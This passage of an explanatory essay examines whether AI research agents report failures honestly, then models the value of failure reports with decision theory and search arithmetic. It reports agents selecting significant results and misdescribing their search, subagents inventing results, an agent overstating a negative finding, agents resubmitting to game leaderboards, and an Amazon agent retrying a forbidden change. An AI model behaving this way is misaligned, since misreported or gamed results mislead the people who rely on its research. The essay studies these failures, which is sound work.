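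To look more closely at how agents choose, the researchers asked Luna for the most statistically compelling finding it could justify using data from a well-known 1994 study of minimum wages and employment in fast-food restaurants. They repeated the request on 3,000 random subsets of the restaurants. The p-values Luna reported bunched just below 0.05. Luna was at least twice as likely to choose each of the four main employment measures when that measure gave the most significant result.

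Luna favoured measures that gave significant results, but it also had a default, the number of full-time-equivalent staff excluding managers. It chose this default 39% of the time even when another measure would have given a more significant result. Two other models reviewed its analyses and judged up to 99.5% of them methodologically sound. An agent can therefore make a defensible choice every time and still favour the choices that produce a finding.

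Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no sign of selecting favourable results on the same data. It declined to lead with its strongest result because "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". It recognised the famous study in about a fifth of sessions, but it still did not select favourable results when the researchers disguised the data. On the simulated data, it reported a false finding three times out of four, so an agent's restraint on one task is weak evidence of how it will behave on another.

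An agent's account of its own search can be equally misleading. In a study of immigration and support for welfare, Luna said its extra analyses were a check, not a way to choose a result. But on subsets of the data, it was 2.4 times as likely to select the same final analysis when that analysis was at least as significant as in the original.

Gunsilius and colleagues had no human comparison group, and a person asked for a compelling finding might well select results too, since the request encourages it. Their experiments show how readily current agents comply, which matters because people who commission research often want a compelling finding.

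### Agents that gave up their best claims

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* provides the strongest evidence on the other side. Its researchers gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 in model use for each, and had the papers' original authors review the results. Of the eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand, seven expected p-hacking (searching for statistically significant results) or cherry-picking, and four expected an agent to misreport or lie about an experiment.

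The researchers found none of this when they went through the logs and code. One agent, studying how to control language models' personas, had planned to report that trained traits carry over to new behaviours, but dropped the claim after an early test found no effect. It later compared its method with a rival given the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's new main claim as well. It spent its last day on a new method, which failed, and it recorded that too. In five cases, subagents (copies to which the main agent had delegated work) invented or misrepresented results, and the main agent caught all five. Both agents wrote code to reproduce every number in their papers.

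The researchers repeated one of the two projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That agent also registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding instead of inventing a positive one. Three main sessions are a small sample, but they lasted days and involved real research questions, so they resemble future alignment research more than most of the experiments above do.

Their negative results were weak. The second agent had to design a detector for new data that differ from the data a model was built for. It tried six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours, with more than a hundred hours left. It then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts. The agent's own AI reviewer had also objected that six failures do not rule out a seventh approach. A laboratory that believed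 the agent's paper would have abandoned a whole family of research directions on very little evidence.

Some of the collaborators considered it close to cheating for an agent to settle early on a negative result, because this avoids the harder work of finding a positive one. The researchers defined cheating more narrowly, as getting a high score for a marketable but unsupported claim. The instructions may have contributed to the behavior, because they required a paper and gave the agent no way to say that it had not found an answer. Whether or not this was cheating, the agent was candid about which directions had failed but overstated how much the failures proved.

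The reviewing system may have encouraged this. Both agents had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which kept rejecting them. The agents usually responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of running better experiments. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave credit for honest-looking negative results without checking the experiments. Codex, which had the fewest mismatches in their study, also produced many small pilot studies that could not have detected a moderate effect. If reviewers reward modest claims, an agent can get good reviews with weak null results, just as it can rank high on a leaderboard with lucky scores.

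### What developers measure

Developers test their models for honesty before release, but mostly on tasks other than research. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), the system card (the safety report published with a model) puts Fable 5's rate of dishonest summaries of coding work at 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research had predicted that the tendency to oversell work would probably shrink within a year. The drop fits that prediction, though Sonnet is a smaller model than Fable.

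The same system card also covers failures in everyday use. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 886 real internal sessions and identified six recurring kinds of failure. Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. A research agent with these habits could honestly summarise what it believed and still report a false null, because it never checked whether the training worked. Anthropic describes the model's overall level of misaligned behaviour, including deception, as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8, the model behind the agents that gave up their best claims. These measures are weak evidence of whether a model will list its dead ends after two days of research.

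### When selective reporting is likely

None of these studies compared the same agents on the same task with and without a leaderboard. The closest comparison happened by chance in Arcadia's second session on the blog post. One agent restarted with an empty memory and began to gather real evidence, but when it lost first place on the leaderboard, it immediately went back to chasing the score.

Whether a leaderboard encourages agents to resubmit the same work for a better score probably depends on how noisy the score is and how long a resubmission takes. Suppose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. Submitting the same work ten times would then raise its best score by about 3 points on average. If a new idea takes as long as ten resubmissions and has a one-in-five chance of adding 5 points, its expected gain is only 1 point, so an agent trying to rank first would do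 better to resubmit. If the standard deviation were half a point, resubmitting would gain about 0.8 points, less than the new idea's expected gain. Ranking work by its average score instead of its best would remove the incentive to resubmit.

This fits the cases fairly well. Resubmitting a blog post to a noisy grader takes almost no time, while finding new evidence for it is slow. In Chen and colleagues' system, every attempt took half an hour of training, and most failures left plenty of room for real improvement. A single number can also lead to selection without any competition, as in the 2025 systems, where the scoring step saw the test results and the paper included only the winner.

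Open questions do not consistently lead agents toward either positive or negative results. Agents that had to provide a compelling finding searched until they had one, while agents that had to satisfy critical reviewers fell back on negative results. The choice of model also matters, since one model reported false findings almost twice as often as another when given the same request and the same kind of data.

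The selective researcher in the original comparison leaves out failures but reports only real successes. Few of the agents that reported selectively were that reliable, because choosing the luckiest result both hides failures and inflates successes. If only 16–29% of claimed improvements are real, a reader has to check three to six of them, on average, to find a real one. Those checks take up some of the time the faster agent saved.

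## What a failure report is worth to the next decision

A failure report helps its reader only if it leads to a better choice of what to do next. Decision theorists measure this benefit as the value of information, the expected gain from deciding with a piece of information rather than without it. Ronald Howard, who developed the idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966), argued that how much an uncertainty matters depends on what is at stake as well as on the probabilities.

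Suppose a reader has several options, and a report might contain any of several results. If *a* stands for an option, *e* for a result and *V* for expected value, then

value of information = Σ *P*(*e*) × max *V*(*a* | *e*) − max *V*(*a*).

The sum weights the value of the best option after each possible result by the probability of that result. The last term is the value of the best option without the report.

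### Two directions and one budget

A laboratory can pursue direction A or direction B, but not both. A works with probability 0.30 and B with probability 0.20, independently, and a success is worth 100. Without more information, the laboratory picks A, for an expected value of 30.

Suppose another researcher has run a pilot of A, a small first test. Such pilots come out negative 80% of the time if A fails and 10% if A works, which makes 59% overall. A negative result lowers the chance that A works from 30% to about 5%, so the laboratory should switch to B. A positive result raises it to about 66%, so the laboratory should stay with A. The table splits each option's expected value by the pilot's result.

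| Choice | Pilot positive (41%) | Pilot negative (59%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Always B | 8.2 | 11.8 | 20 |
| Better option each time | 27 | 11.8 | 38.8 |

The report is therefore worth 8.8. All of that value comes from negative results, because after a positive one the laboratory does what it would have done anyway. Knowing for certain whether A works would be worth 14, so even this noisy pilot provides more than half the value of certainty.

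If A instead had only a 15% chance of working, the laboratory would start out preferring B, and only a positive pilot would change its choice. The report would then raise the expected value from 20 to 27.4, with the whole gain coming from positive results. Failure reports are therefore most useful when they cover directions that readers already favour, and success reports when they cover directions that readers neglect. In Anthropic's experiments, a convincing report on the limits of the agents' favourite technique against sycophancy could have redirected many of them, whereas in the weak-to-strong work the useful news was that directions the researchers doubted had succeeded.

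### Why free evidence cannot hurt an ideal reader

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational decision-maker never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof, which the table above illustrates. Without the report, the laboratory has to pick one row and accept both of its entries, whereas the report lets it pick the largest entry in each column. The sum of those entries is at least the best row's total, and the two are equal only if the same row is best in both columns.

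Others had come close to the result earlier. Torsell describes an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the logician Janina Hosiasson, who compared a gambler's expected gains with more and with less information. Good added that consulting a record of evidence one already has also counts as an observation. His theorem therefore applies to deciding whether to open a file of old failures as well as whether to run a new experiment.

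The theorem has several assumptions:

- The evidence costs nothing to obtain or read.
- The reader has a definite probability for every relevant possibility and updates it by Bayes' rule.
- After reading, the reader picks the option with the highest expected value.
- Looking at the evidence does not itself change how well the options work.

*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unqualified conclusion "clearly false" and examines what the proof assumes. Research can easily violate one of those assumptions. If a failure report lists the test questions a method got wrong, later agents that read it may tune their own methods to those questions, which would make the test less useful.

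The theorem also concerns only the gain the reader expects, which is an average over possible outcomes, calculated with the reader's own probabilities. In the example, that average includes a 3% chance that A works but its pilot comes out negative, so the laboratory abandons a direction that would have succeeded. If the reader's probabilities are wrong, the expected gain may turn out to be a loss.

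### What readers can infer from silence

The selective researcher would report a positive pilot and leave out a negative one. A reader who knows this might treat silence as bad news. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models this kind of inference with a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but cannot lie about them. A salesman with the best possible facts reveals them. Buyers then conclude that a silent salesman has something worse, so a salesman with the second-best facts does better to reveal them too, and so on down to the worst. In equilibrium, buyers assume the worst about anything withheld, and the salesman discloses everything that matters to them.

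If the laboratory knows that the pilot of A took place, it can reason the same way. It switches to B whenever it hears nothing, so its expected value is 38.8, the same as with full reporting.

Milgrom's argument assumes that buyers can tell when the salesman is withholding something. Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) asked why company managers keep quiet about information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move their share price without affecting the firm's earnings. Gao's *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) explains that, in this line of work, senders can withhold evidence because the audience doesn't know whether they have any. A sender with bad news can then stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news.

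Suppose the laboratory thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone ran the pilot. Reporting every result raises the expected value to 34.4, halfway between 30 and 38.8. If the researcher reports only positives, silence lowers the laboratory's estimate of the chance that A works from 30% to 20.75%. That is still slightly better than B, so the laboratory stays with A whatever it hears, and the selective reports are worth nothing. Silence justifies switching to B only if the chance that the pilot was run exceeds about 53%.

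| Chance that the pilot took place | Researcher reports everything | Researcher reports only positives | Gain from failure reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 32.2 | 30.0 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 34.4 | 30.0 | 4.4 |
| 53% | 34.7 | 30.0 | 4.7 |
| 75% | 36.6 | 34.1 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 38.8 | 38.8 | 0.0 |

A failure report adds most when, without it, the reader would be least sure whether a direction had failed or had never been tried. It adds little if the researcher probably never tried the direction, and nothing if the researcher certainly did.

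With the same figures, suppose the candid researcher is 1.5 times slower, and so only two-thirds as likely to have tested A by the time the laboratory must choose. If the selective researcher has a 60% chance of having tested A, the candid one has a 40% chance and still does better, with an expected value of 33.5 against 31.3. If the chances are 90% and 60%, the selective researcher does better, with 36.9 against 35.3. The two are equal when the selective researcher's chance is about 77%. The example favours candour, though, because the laboratory already prefers A. If it preferred B, failure reports about A would be worth nothing and the faster researcher would always be the better choice.

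The calculation also assumes that readers interpret silence correctly, and people often don't. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people played a disclosure game in which senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. When the researcher reports only positives, a laboratory that ignores silence stays at 30 in every row of the table. At a 75% chance of a pilot, failure reports are worth 6.6 to that laboratory, compared with 2.5 to one that reasons perfectly. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) presents a model of science in which readers who make this mistake often come to accept false claims.

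Readers' scepticism may not make an AI agent more forthcoming, either. Milgrom's salesman discloses because buyers punish silence. An agent that omits failures because of its training or the software around it will keep omitting them unless readers' reactions affect its reward or instructions.

### When nobody knows how much an agent tried

To apply the 53% threshold, a reader needs to estimate the probability that the pilot took place. If a fast agent leaves no list of what it tested, the reader may only be able to put that probability between 20% and 90%. When the agent reports nothing about A, A's chance of working could then be anywhere from 9% to 27%, which doesn't help the reader choose between A and B.

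In this situation, a laboratory can have reason to refuse even free evidence. Bradley and Steele (2015) show in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* that Good's theorem does not hold for people with imprecise probabilities under the plausible existing decision theories. Suppose a cautious laboratory judges each option by its worst case. If it hears nothing, it will switch to B, since A might have only a 9% chance. But switching is a mistake if the pilot probably never took place, so looking for a report and then reacting this way could be worth as little as 23.8. The laboratory would do better not to look and to take its 30. If the researcher reports everything, this problem disappears, because silence then means that there was no pilot, and the expected value is at least 31.8 across the whole range.

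The difficulty grows when an agent can test the same thing repeatedly. *Strategic Private Experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014) models someone who tries to persuade a decision-maker that a claim is true by running experiments in private and showing only the favourable ones. In one example, the claim starts at even odds and each experiment gives the right answer seven times in eight. One favourable result raises the probability of the claim to 87.5% if the experimenter would have stopped after a single failure, but to only 81% if they would have tried a second time. By the same arithmetic, the probability rises to only about 58% if they would have tried up to ten times.

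In this example, if persuading the decision-maker is worth at least eight times the cost of an experiment, the experimenter keeps going until a favourable result turns up, whether or not the claim is true, so a single success carries no information. If experiments are free, no number of selected successes can persuade a rational reader. An agent that does not pay for its own runs is close to this case. The model describes repeated tests of one claim, such as rerunning a method with new random seeds, and applies less directly to an agent that tries a new direction after each failure.

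In a chain of agents, each one may also inherit a record that its predecessors have already filtered. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (Antić and Pei, 2026) models a chain in which each agent makes one observation, sometimes receives those that its predecessor passed on, and decides which to hand down. Each agent wants its successor to be optimistic. As handovers become more reliable, the agents become more selective, and in the limit they conceal everything except the most favourable kind of observation.

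This happens because every good observation in the record implies another stretch of hidden bad ones around it, and the stretches get longer as handovers fail less often. If one observation in ten is good, each stretch averages about one bad observation when half the handovers fail, and about eight when 1% fail. Only very strong good news outweighs that inference. In Dye's setting, by contrast, a sender who is more likely to have evidence conceals less. Antić and Pei's result applies to research agents only if they gain from their successors' optimism, for example because an agent gets credit when others adopt its method. Agents that only want the group to find a solution have no such reason to hide anything.

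Readers can recover much of the lost information if they learn how much research the researcher did. Gao finds that senders conceal less as their audience becomes more certain how much data the senders have, and conceal nothing once the audience knows. Henry (2009), in *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results*, finds something similar when readers can't observe the researcher's effort. Felgenhauer and Schulte explain that the researcher in Henry's model fixes the amount of research in advance, so readers can infer it. The researcher then discloses everything, but has to do extra research to avoid suspicion. This extra research can benefit society, so a rule that forces disclosure may do harm.

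The laboratory choosing between A and B would need only a list of the directions tested. If A is on the list and the researcher has not reported a success, the pilot was negative. Such a list takes far less work to produce than a set of failure reports, but it works only if the researcher reports every success, and it omits the conditions and causes of the failures.

### Reports that change no decision

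Many failure reports will not change what their reader does. With the same pilot and the same alternative, a negative result makes the laboratory switch from A to B only if A's initial chance of working was between 20% and 67%. Below 20%, the laboratory would have chosen B anyway, and above 67%, A is still the better choice after the failure. In both cases, the formula gives the report a value of zero for this laboratory's decision.

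But reports that are worthless individually can be valuable together. Suppose A starts at 70%. One negative pilot lowers it to about 23%, still above B, so the laboratory doesn't change its choice. Two independent negative pilots lower it to less than 4%, and the laboratory switches to B. Together the two reports are worth 3.3, though each alone is worth zero. A researcher who discards each failure because it wouldn't change anyone's mind may therefore be discarding useful evidence, particularly about popular directions, where it takes several failures to change a reader's choice.

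The value of a failure report also depends on who reads it and when. A report that doesn't change one laboratory's current decision may still matter to another that has a different second-best option, or to one that can pursue more research directions and would otherwise repeat the test.

### Readers who cannot read everything

Reading takes time, so in practice the evidence is never quite free. According to the Bayesian lore that Wheeler describes, apparent exceptions to Good's principle all involve a hidden cost of learning, which should be counted and weighed against the benefit of a better decision. Suppose a success is worth $10,000, so that the pilot report on A is worth $880. At $25 for the reader's time, as estimated earlier, the report is well worth reading. But if the laboratory must read 200 failure reports to find the one about A, the reading costs $5,000, which is more than the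 report is worth. The value of a large record therefore depends heavily on whether readers can go straight to the reports on the directions they are considering.

When readers can take in only part of the evidence, it matters who chooses that part. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can absorb only a limited number of observations, and in one equilibrium the salesman always shows the most favourable ones. The buyer can still infer that the rest are no better than the worst one shown, but only if the buyer knows how many observations there are.

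A limit on how much a reader can take in also weakens a defence against repeated testing. In Felgenhauer and Schulte's model, a reader can demand several successes instead of one, which discourages experimenters who are losing faith in the claim. If the reader can take in at most five successes, and experiments are right seven times in eight, this defence fails once persuasion is worth 40 times the cost of an experiment. They suggest that strict rules about which arguments count can help, because they make favourable results harder to get.

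Readers who filter evidence for themselves may discard reports of failure. Compte (2023), in *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs*, argues that people with limited capacity have reason to ignore weak evidence, and that those who do not correct for this end up favouring theories with strong, rare confirmations and weak, frequent disconfirmations. Many research directions fit that description. Suppose a direction starts at even odds, one striking success multiplies the odds by five, and each of twenty weak null results reduces them by 10%. All the evidence together lowers the chance that the direction works from 50% to 38%, but a reader who skips the null results will put it at 83%. One summary combining the weak null results would help such readers more than twenty separate reports.

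### Readers who trust a report too much

A failure report may be wrong about what happened in the experiment. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends Good's result to readers who are uncertain about the evidence itself, so a partly trusted report can still be useful. In one set of records examined by Shi and colleagues, a fifth of the "no improvement" readings were really gains. If the laboratory allows for that error rate, a reported failure leaves A with a 17% chance of success instead of 5%. The laboratory should still switch to B, but the margin is small. If it were less than about 75% confident that the pilot really was negative, it should stay with A.

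Trusting the report fully is more dangerous when the test was weak. Suppose the pilot was so small that it comes out negative 60% of the time even when A works, but the laboratory believes the figure is 10%. After a negative result, A still has a 24% chance of working, so the laboratory should stay with it. Instead, it switches, and its expected value falls to 26.8, compared with 30 if it had no report. Switching after every negative result lowers expected value whenever the pilot misses a working direction more than about 47% of the time.

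Good's theorem does not protect this laboratory, because the laboratory expects a gain on the basis of a false belief about the pilot. The agent that declared its detector impossible after six failed attempts invited the same mistake from its readers. They could have avoided the mistake by asking how often such tests would miss a detector that works.

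## How much search a record of dead ends saves

Choosing between A and B was a single decision, but finding a method that works usually takes many in sequence, and one failure report can affect all the later ones. To estimate the total saving, suppose that exactly one of *N* directions works, that each is equally likely to be the one, and that test results are always correct. A series of agents tests one direction at a time until one of them finds the direction that works.

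If every agent reads a full record of past failures, nobody tests the same direction twice. The solution is equally likely to turn up at any point in the search, so finding it among *N* directions takes (*N* + 1)/2 tests on average. Without a record, each agent picks a direction at random, and every test has a 1-in-*N* chance of success no matter how many came before it. The search then takes *N* tests on average. With 100 directions, a record reduces the average from 100 tests to 50.5.

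The break-even slowdown is the ratio of the two averages,

2*N* / (*N* + 1),

which is 1.98 for 100 directions and approaches 2 as the number grows. In this model, the candid researcher can be almost twice as slow over each direction, and no more. Reports of success make no difference, because the first success ends the search.

The same result follows from the earlier formula, in which *r* is the average number of repeated tests that one failure report prevents. With a record, the search includes 49.5 failed tests on average. Without one, it includes 99, and half of those repeat an earlier failure. Each report therefore prevents one repeat, so *r* is 1 and the break-even slowdown is about 1 + 1 = 2. (The exact figure is slightly lower because the candid researcher also takes longer over the test that succeeds.)

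### Agents that keep private notes

Few agents forget everything after each test. More often, an agent keeps notes during one campaign of work, and the next agent starts without them. Suppose each campaign covers up to *L* different directions. It then has an *L*/*N* chance of including the solution. On average, *N*/*L* − 1 campaigns fail first and use up *N* − *L* tests, and the successful campaign takes another (*L* + 1)/2. The total is

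*N* − (*L* − 1)/2.

| Directions per campaign (*L*) | Average tests, *N* = 100 | Break-even slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.98 |
| 10 | 95.5 | 1.89 |
| 50 | 75.5 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 1.00 |

Private notes save little search unless one campaign covers a large part of the space. If an agent tests ten of the hundred directions and passes nothing on, its successors are almost as badly off as if it had kept no notes. But if an agent can test all hundred itself, reporting failures to others only takes time away from this search.

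Agents that work in parallel need a shared record even if each has a perfect memory. In the next table, each agent tests one direction per round and never repeats its own tests, but may repeat another agent's.

| Agents | Average rounds, private notes | Average rounds, shared record | Break-even slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 33.8 | 25.5 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 17.2 | 10.5 | 1.64 |
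| 9 | 10.5 | 6.1 | 1.73 |

A laboratory can get the same saving without failure reports by dividing the list among the agents in advance. Nine agents with eleven or twelve directions each also need 6.1 rounds on average. This is an advantage of the separate starting points that Anthropic gave its nine agents in the weak-to-strong experiment. But it works only if somebody can list all the candidate directions beforehand, which is rarely possible.

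### When some directions look better than others

The limit of 2 assumes that all directions are equally likely to work. Suppose instead that ten directions have a 5% chance each and the other ninety share the remaining 50% equally. Agents with a record test the likeliest ten first and need 30.5 tests on average. Agents without one still need 100 if they choose each direction in proportion to its chance of working, because they keep retesting the likeliest ten. The break-even slowdown rises to 3.3. If the agents without a record spread their choices optimally, they need 80 tests, and the break-even slowdown is 2.6. An agent that always started with the single direction it thought likeliest and forgot the result would never test another.

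Search theorists have studied a similar problem. *Parallel Exhaustive Search without Coordination* (2015) considers searchers who open boxes in a long row, looking for a treasure, and cannot tell one another which boxes are empty. The best speedup over a single searcher that two searchers can guarantee is 9/8, and a large number *k* can guarantee only about *k*/4, compared with *k* under perfect coordination. *Parallel Linear Search with no Coordination for a Randomly Placed Treasure* (2016) finds that the speedup improves to about *k*/3 if the treasure's position is random instead of the worst possible one. Both results measure search time relative to how far along the row the treasure lies, so delays over the first few boxes count heavily. If agents agree about which ideas are most promising, the first few boxes correspond to those ideas.

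The 2015 paper also gives a reason to favour speed. Its comparison assumes that coordination takes no effort, and when coordination takes a lot of effort or is prone to errors, searching without it may be better. A factor of four is large, but if reporting multiplied a laboratory's work by more than that, the search would take longer overall.

All these figures assume that a solution exists. If none of the hundred directions works, agents with a full record know after 100 tests that they have tried them all. Agents without a record will have tried only about 63 different directions after 100 random tests, and they won't know which ones.

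### Why reasons matter more than lists

So far, each failure has ruled out only the direction that the agent tested. A failure with a known cause can rule out many more. For example, Anthropic's label-correcting method failed on production data because of weak preferences, which could also make any other method that relied on them fail.

If the hundred directions fall into ten families of ten, the candid researcher can also state in each failure report whether the whole family is hopeless. Agents can then test one direction from a family and move on if the family is hopeless. On average, they test one direction in each of 4.5 hopeless families before reaching the right one, and then need 5.5 tests to find the solution within it. The search takes 10 tests, compared with 50.5 if the reports only list which directions failed and 100 if failures go unreported.

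Researchers cannot always explain a failure, but even occasional explanations help a lot. Suppose agents keep working on a family of ten directions until somebody diagnoses the family as hopeless or they have tested all ten.

| Content of the failure reports | Average tests |
|---|---|
| No reports | 100 |
| Names of failed directions only | 50.5 |
| Names, and a correct diagnosis in one report in five | 25.6 |
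| Names, and a correct diagnosis in half the reports | 14.5 |
| Names, and a correct diagnosis in every report | 10 |

If every report includes a diagnosis, the candid researcher could spend ten times as long on each direction as a researcher who leaves no record, or about five times as long as one who reports only the names, and still finish as soon. That leaves a lot of time for finding causes. The first few diagnoses save the most tests. Raising the share of reports with a diagnosis from none to one in five saves about 25 tests, while raising it from half to all saves fewer than five.

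Real research directions cluster. Wen and colleagues used Claude to sort their agents' ideas into eleven families, such as self-training, data filtering and changes to the loss function (the quantity that training minimises). But the families in the model are unusually tidy, since one test determines the outcome for ten directions and the diagnosis is never wrong. A mistaken diagnosis would be worse than a mistaken entry in a list, because it could lead everyone to drop nine untested directions.

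### Searching against a deadline

An agent with no memory wastes few tests early on, when there is little to repeat. After ten random tests, the next one has just under a 10% chance of being a repeat. This gives a fast agent an advantage when the deadline is close.

If the memoryless agent searches the same hundred separate directions 1.5 times as fast as the candid agent, it can run 1.5*m* tests in the time the candid agent runs *m*. The candid agent's chance of success is *m*/100. Each of the memoryless agent's tests has a 1% chance of success, so its overall chance is 1 − 0.99^(1.5*m*).

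| Tests the candid researcher has time for | Candid researcher succeeds | Faster, memoryless agent succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 14% |
| 30 | 30% | 36% |
| 58 | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| 80 | 80% | 70% |
| 100 | 100% | 78% |

The fast agent has the better chance of success if the candid agent can complete 58 or fewer of the 100 tests before the deadline. Its average search is still longer, because it needs 100 tests on average and the candid agent needs only 50.5. At 1.5 times the speed, those 100 tests take as long as 67 of the candid agent's. If the fast agent keeps private notes for the whole period, it never repeats a test and does better than the candid agent at any deadline. It kept such notes in the earlier example with a five-day deadline, which is why it won there.

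Explaining why dead ends failed can reverse the result. With ten families and a diagnosis in every report, the candid researcher has a 55% chance of finding the solution within ten tests, compared with 14% for the faster, memoryless agent in the same time. Even if the diagnoses made the candid researcher five times slower than the memoryless agent, instead of 1.5 times, it would still lead by 55% to about 40%. A laboratory in a hurry may therefore gain little from a complete list of dead ends but a good deal from an explanation of the first few.

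### Do agents do better with failure reports?

The calculations assume that agents make good use of what they read. Several research groups tested this assumption in 2026 by adding failure reports to an agent's memory or removing them.

*MetaShare* (Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the content of failure records matters or any extra text would help as much. Its agents repeatedly modify their own instructions, tools and code. The system scores each modification and stores a short description of it with the change in score, and later agents see up to five of the best modifications and five of the worst. When the researchers replaced the failure records with shuffled ones of the same length, so that descriptions no longer matched results, median accuracy across five runs on 225 programming tasks fell from 45% to 38%, so the content clearly mattered. But shuffled records can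 steer agents away from good ideas, so they may be worse than no records, and the seven-point gap may overstate how much accurate records help.

On a different task, predicting whether a research paper would be accepted, Bhutani and colleagues compared agents that saw only past successes with agents that also saw past failures. Seeing the failures raised accuracy from 69% to 73% on the data used to choose the best agent. The search reached its best agent after 60 rounds instead of 63, a far smaller saving than the halving in the simple model. One likely reason is that these agents could keep inventing new modifications instead of working through a fixed list, so they were less likely to repeat old ones.

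*Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (Wang, 2026) tested records that include the reasons for each failure. After a failed attempt, a second agent reads the code and output and writes a short record of what failed, why, how widely the failure applies and what to try instead. The next agent has to accept or reject each record and justify the choice before making its own attempt. The main test used 38 scientific programming tasks.

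| Help given to the agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| First attempt, no help | 12 (31.6%) |
| New attempt, no help | 12 (31.6%) |
| New attempt with one failure record | 14 (36.8%) |
| Three attempts with raw code and error output | 17 (44.7%) |
| Fourth attempt with one record of three failures | 18 (47.4%) |

One record helped with two more tasks, which could easily be luck. The last method beat raw output by a single task, and it also had an extra attempt. One case does show how a diagnosis can work. An agent had to predict one person's brain signals from another's, and three times in a row it built a neural network that ran out of time. In the record, the second agent identified slow computation as the common cause, which in the model's terms means it recognised the three failures as one family. It suggested a simple linear regression, which passed.

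Wang's other test involved three open problems about waves in a recently introduced system of equations. Agents with no records solved none of the three, agents with only records of past successes solved one, and agents with only failure records solved all three. The comparison between no records and failure records rests on only six attempts. If failure records made no difference, all three successes would still occur in the attempts with failure records one time in twenty. For one problem, the failure records also named a setting that had already worked from exactly the same starting conditions, which gave the agent part of a solution.

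These experiments also give a rough idea of how much computation honest reporting takes. Wang reports a median of about 53,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) for a first attempt, a record and a retry. The record took about 19,000 of these, slightly more than either attempt. An agent that wrote such a record after every failure would use about 2.1 times as many tokens per direction, which is just over the break-even point for a bare list. On tasks this short, a record makes up for the tokens it uses only if it rules out more than one direction or several agents read it.

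Memory of failures may also affect which ideas agents propose. *EvoScientist* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed the memory of failed directions from a system that generates research proposals. A language model compared proposals made with and without this memory on 30 research questions, and rated those made without it less feasible in 63% of cases and more feasible in 10%. Nobody ran the proposals to check these ratings. The system also marks a direction as failed if the agent cannot get any code to run within its budget, so some of the "failed" directions may only have been hard to program.

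### Agents that read the record and fail anyway

A list of dead ends does little for an agent that cannot think of anything else to try. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) gave the same list to a single agent and to a team of agents that propose and criticise experiments on a shared forum. Both started from the same well-tuned program for training a small language model, and each experiment took five minutes. The team made seven improvements in 93 experiments, although one of them was only a new measurement of the starting point. The single agent made none in 100. It kept adjusting settings that were already close to their best values and never proposed the change that gave the team its first improvement. This difficulty does not appear in the model because every agent there starts with a list of all hundred directions.

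Sharing helped the agents much more on some tasks than on others. When Gao and colleagues removed the shared record and the discussion, so that each agent worked alone, the agents made about 70% as much progress on the language model. The score fell from 0.92 to 0.44 on a problem about cell communication, but only from 0.87 to 0.85 on predicting a drug side effect. The isolated agents also lost access to one another's successes, so failure reports can account for only part of these differences.

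Agents can also misunderstand why they failed. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a puzzle where the player removes boards by moving screws into free holes. Filling the last hole without releasing a board makes the puzzle unsolvable, but the game gives no warning. The researchers took 24 failed attempts, restarted the puzzle and let agents try again with no memory, with the full history, or with a summary the agent had written of its failure. None of the 126 retries succeeded, including those from a repeat with other models. In 79% of cases the agent reached exactly the same dead end, and a full history did not make this less common.

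The summaries reported the failures but gave the wrong reason for them. All 24 attributed the failure to a slip or missing information, such as a click that had not registered. None mentioned that the holes had run out, and 15 recommended that the next attempt continue with the plan that had failed. An agent that trusted the click explanation, for example, would try to click more reliably.

The experiment cannot show how much a correct explanation would have helped, because nobody supplied one and no agent succeeded under any condition. Other results in the study suggest that correct information helps, but only to a limited extent. When the researchers told agents that the board was lost, 23 of 24 recovered from the dead end, compared with 8 of 24 without the hint, but none then solved the puzzle. Across all six games, a card stating the rules raised the share of rules agents could state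 correctly from 43% to 88%, but raised the share of levels they completed only from 50% to 60%.

### Agents that ignore the record

In the search model, an agent never retries a dead end it has read about, but agents at Amazon did, according to *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The company used research agents for twelve weeks to improve two parts of its book recommendation system. On one of these parts, an agent tried training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) at least six times, although its instructions stated that this had failed and told it not to try again. The agents tended to justify such retries by arguing that circumstances had changed.

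Retrying a rejected change is sometimes justified. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026) therefore proposes a measure called the repeated-bad rate, which counts a proposal only if it repeats a rejected change and gives no new reason to expect a better result. Applying the measure still takes judgement, because an agent can always come up with a reason.

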